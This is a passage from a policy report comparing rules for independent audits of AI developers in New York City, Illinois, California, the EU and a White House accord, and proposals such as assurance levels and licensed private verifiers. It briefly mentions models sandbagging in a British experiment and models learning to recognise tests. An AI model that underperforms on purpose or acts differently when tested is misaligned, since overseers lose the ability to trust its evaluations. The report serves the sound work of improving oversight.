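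The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, track whether employers renew their audits each year and ask the technology office for advice. Timko and Schmidt, whose company sells bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, report that the department had not followed up on its few enforcement actions to make sure employers fixed the problems.

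Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, which would total more than $500,000 over a year. But an employer that posts nothing has had little reason to expect a fine, and posting a bad ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois has gone further than any other American state in requiring audits of frontier developers. California and New York already require large developers to publish safety frameworks, their written plans for managing catastrophic risks. These plans must say how the developers use outside assessors, but the developers do not have to undergo an audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit every year from 2028. The bill passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026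 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The auditor must say whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and reporting, describe any significant departures, and assess the developer's internal controls.

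This is an audit of compliance, so a clean report would not mean that the auditor had found the developer's models safe. The developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. If it sets a threshold too high, an auditor could still truthfully report that it had followed its framework. The Act requires each framework to cover certain subjects, including cybersecurity and risks from models used only inside the company. That is better than letting the developer decide everything, but the developer still writes most of the standard it has to meet.

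The developer also chooses the auditor and may pay it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the next year, so the main incentive for auditor shopping remains. The Act's definitions do not explain what counts as a financial interest, so it is unclear whether the term covers selling the developer other services or accepting free use of its models, as METR did for the Hugging Face inquiry.

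Auditors have a legal right to access all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. METR had no such right at OpenAI. However, the developer may make auditors read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These limits may protect real secrets, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend an unwelcome finding months later. The section on audits also does not expressly mention running the models or interviewing staff, and a company could argue that neither is "material".

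Employees who warn an auditor have less explicit protection than those who go to the state. The Act forbids retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to the state, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it does not list the auditor among those recipients. Another Illinois law may protect some of these employees, but those who fear retaliation would probably prefer that the Act name the auditor.

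Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy, and send the copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may first remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The state can also ask to see the report, but the Act lets the developer make the same kinds of redaction for officials, so the Act as written does not guarantee that anyone in government will read the full version.

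The auditor must recommend improvements where the developer has fallen short. The Act doesn't require the developer to adopt them or the auditor to follow up. A later audit may show that a problem remains, but a year is a long time in AI development, and the developer may have hired a different firm by then.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if a developer skips the audit altogether. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and a thorough audit could plausibly cost more. Bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine, particularly those that supported the law, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, according to *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026).

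### Who is qualified to audit

During the debate, Illinois state senator Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from acting as the auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Lawmakers then amended the bill to require auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards".

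Frontier AI safety has no established equivalent of the standards accountants use. The technology industry group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certifications. TechNet represents companies that might prefer lighter rules, but Malackowski and Malackowski similarly argue that the Act describes a profession that does not yet exist. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence from the companies.

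Illinois does not license these auditors or recheck their work. If a developer hires a firm that reads its documents for a week and finds nothing, the state may have no way to tell that report from a careful one.

### California's registry and voluntary verifiers

California has taken almost the opposite approach. Two laws signed on 9 September 2026 will let the state supervise AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

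The first, SB 813, creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors that have shown they can assess the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The agency must also decide how to suspend verifiers for conflicts of interest, false statements or poor work. The company being assessed may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but the law does not require it to report its audit findings.

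The second law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate auditors, remove them from the registry and refer cases to the attorney general.

Lawmakers weakened one safeguard. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with an auditee for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired can apply as soon as the audit ends.

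Virginia may follow California. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the state has told a legislative commission to recommend how to license private AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The coalition campaigns for third-party audits and advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills.

### Outside evaluators in the EU code

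The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It concentrates on testing models. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to supplement their own tests of their most capable models with tests by qualified outside evaluators, who must get adequate access, information and time.

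A developer can skip the outside tests in two main cases. The first is when it can show that the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. The second is when it has searched properly for evaluators, for example through a public call, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it also means that developers don't have to wait for more evaluators to become available.

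The developer chooses the evaluators and reports to the EU's AI Office on the tests. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The code is better suited than Illinois's rules to finding a dangerous ability in a model, but the public learns less about what an evaluator found.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord on AI safety. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that each company is to have four layers: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that oversees all three. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding".

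The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026. They will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies must hire an auditor for their controls by 31 December, but they have until 31 January to put minimum standards for those controls in place. An auditor hired on the last day would have only 31 days before the board committee is due to meet. METR has suggested that fully investigating a single incident could take weeks or months, so the committees will probably have little from the auditors to consider at their first reviews.

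The accord also names no common auditor or testing method, leaving each company to choose its own, although the signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could therefore keep the promise with a demanding audit and another with a superficial one. The criticism is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements.

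One strength of the accord is that it makes the internal team responsible for getting identified problems fixed and the board committee responsible for making sure this happens. But the committee is part of the company being audited, so staff could tell directors that a problem has been fixed without an outsider checking. News accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish what the auditors find.

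| | New York City | Illinois | California | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | Employer | Developer | Developer, if it wants an audit | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays? | Usually the employer or software vendor | Developer | Developer may pay | Not specified | Presumably the developer |
| Access | Hiring data | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Not specified in SB 813 | "Adequate" access to the model | Not specified |
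| Publication | Summary of results | Summary and redacted report | Verifiers report on methods and funding | AI Office informed; public summary if necessary | Board committee informed |
| Remediation | No duty to act on the ratio | Recommendations, with no required follow-up | No duty to verify repairs in SB 813 | Developer manages the risk | Internal team and board committee |
| Oversight of auditors | No licensing | No licensing | Registration and removal | No licensing | None specified |

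All of these rules let the auditee choose its auditor, and none requires an outsider to confirm that problems have been fixed. California provides the most supervision of auditors, while Illinois has the clearest legal right of access and the firmest duty to publish. A developer that operates in both states might have a registered auditor carry out a compulsory audit, but neither state's law requires both.

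The Illinois Act also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal version would have to require independent audits, so a voluntary accord probably would not qualify. The accord says that binding rules may eventually make sense. If Congress or a federal agency turned it into such rules, Illinois would have to decide whether they were strict enough.

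### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how much checking the auditor did. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose in January 2026. The levels range from short audits of particular AI systems to continuous checks that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

At Level 1, an auditor examines a system for a limited time, with limited inside information. This is close to the best outside testing that developers already accept. The auditor can conclude that the tests revealed no serious problem, assuming the developer's information is accurate. At Level 2, the auditor sees more confidential evidence and looks more closely at how the company works, so the auditor can check more of the company's claims. Brundage and colleagues see this as a realistic near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

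A Level 3 auditor takes even less on trust. Level 4 is meant to let an auditor rule out serious deception by the developer confidently enough for rival governments to rely on the result in a treaty. Reliable methods for doing this do not exist yet. Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades and still cannot prove that a state has declared everything.

The levels would make it harder for a company to present a brief test as a full audit. Under this system, the Hugging Face investigators might have reached Level 1 or a little higher for the week they studied, because they relied on OpenAI for nearly all their records. Readers who saw "Level 1" at the top of the report would have known about that reliance immediately.

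However, a level describes the access and effort behind an audit, and auditors do not always find more faults by putting in more effort. In the British experiment on sandbagging, auditors with extensive access still wrongly concluded that three models were sandbagging. To learn how reliable a Level 2 audit is, someone would have to measure its miss rate, for example by giving auditors models with planted faults.

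Brundage and colleagues also want a body that oversees the auditors, much as the PCAOB inspects accounting firms. It could set standards, check that an audit deserves its stated level and reread a sample of the auditors' files. It would need access to unredacted evidence, which the Illinois Act does not give even to the state. Brundage has an interest in the idea because he leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier AI, but the proposal addresses a real problem. In New York City, nobody checked the enforcers' reviews until the Comptroller did so more than two years after enforcement began.

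### Licensed private verifiers

Some reformers want governments to go beyond registering auditors and let licensed private organisations do much of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. The government decides what results it wants, such as a very low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It then licenses private regulators that can show they have a way to achieve those results. Every developer must hire one of these regulators but can choose which, and the regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods.

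Hadfield and Clark argue mainly that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. A private regulator could pay competitive salaries, work in several countries and change its tests when a new model makes the old ones useless. The argument has become more persuasive as models have learned to recognise tests, because a law that required a particular test could be out of date within months.

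Fathom, a non-profit, took up a version of this idea in California. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill. An early draft would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if an approved organisation had certified their models. Supporters hoped this would encourage companies to accept stricter checks than the law required. Under the final law, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as conclusive. That seems wise, because legal protection would have made a certificate valuable even if the certifier had done little checking.

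Critics of private verifiers argue that competition rewards leniency, as it did when factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. The public benefits from a strict verifier, but the companies being verified are the ones that hire it.

Supporters reply that a verifier's reputation and licence depend on honest work. The Transparency Coalition argues that a single case of fraud can destroy an auditor, citing Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. But EY survived the Wirecard scandal, and KPMG survived its use of stolen inspection lists. Losing a licence is a more convincing threat, if the government can tell which verifiers deserve to lose theirs.

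That would be difficult if the government judged verifiers by results alone, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose the clients of a strict verifier each have a 0.1% chance of causing one in a given year, and the clients of a lenient verifier a 1% chance. If each verifier has five clients, the strict one has a 98.5% chance of getting through three years without a catastrophe:

0.999<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.985

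For the lenient one, the chance is still 86%:

0.99<sup>15</sup> ≈ 0.860

Three years without an accident would therefore give the government very little evidence about which verifier's clients were ten times as dangerous as the other's. It would have to judge the verifiers by more common events, such as near misses, or by repeating some of their audits.

American hospital inspection already works much like a market of licensed verifiers, and the approved accreditors missed most of the faulty hospitals that state inspectors identified. Company auditors, by contrast, seem to become more careful when the PCAOB can inspect them. These cases suggest that a licence does little unless the government also rechecks the work. California's new laws allow investigations of auditors, but at least SB 813 does not require the state to repeat a sample of their audits.

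Government inspectors are the main alternative, at least for the most dangerous abilities. They have no clients to lose, and they can more easily handle secret information about weapons. But governments would have to compete with AI companies for the same few experts, and public enforcers can also do superficial work when they lack staff or technical help, as New York City's experience shows. It might work best to have private auditors do most of the checking and a small, well-paid public team repeat some of it.

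### Pooling the money for audits

A less radical reform would keep private auditors but stop developers from paying them directly. Developers would contribute to a common fund, and a public agency would pay the auditors from it, as researchers did in Gujarat. Contributions could depend on developers' revenue or the number of models they release, so choosing a cheaper or friendlier auditor wouldn't save them money.

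Under the Act, Illinois already charges each large developer a share of what it costs to administer the law, but developers pay auditors' fees separately. If the state collected those fees too, and six developers each needed a $3 million audit every year, it would have to collect $18 million a year, a small amount for companies of this size. The legislature would have to authorise the change.

Pooling the money would not be enough if developers still chose their auditors, so the state would also have to assign the auditors, as the researchers did in Gujarat. But Gujarat had 34 audit firms to choose from, and Illinois may have only a few qualified candidates in 2028, some with ties to a competitor of the company they would audit. A developer would have good reason to object to such an auditor, so the state would need to allow challenges for genuine conflicts of interest without letting companies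 reject auditors for being strict.

A central payer can also make mistakes. If the agency sets the fee too low, auditors will do less thorough work. If it becomes friendly with the companies, it may assign them lenient auditors. Illinois could start smaller by charging all developers a modest fee to fund one surprise re-audit a year, by a team the state selects. With six developers, each would have about a one in six chance of being re-audited in a given year.
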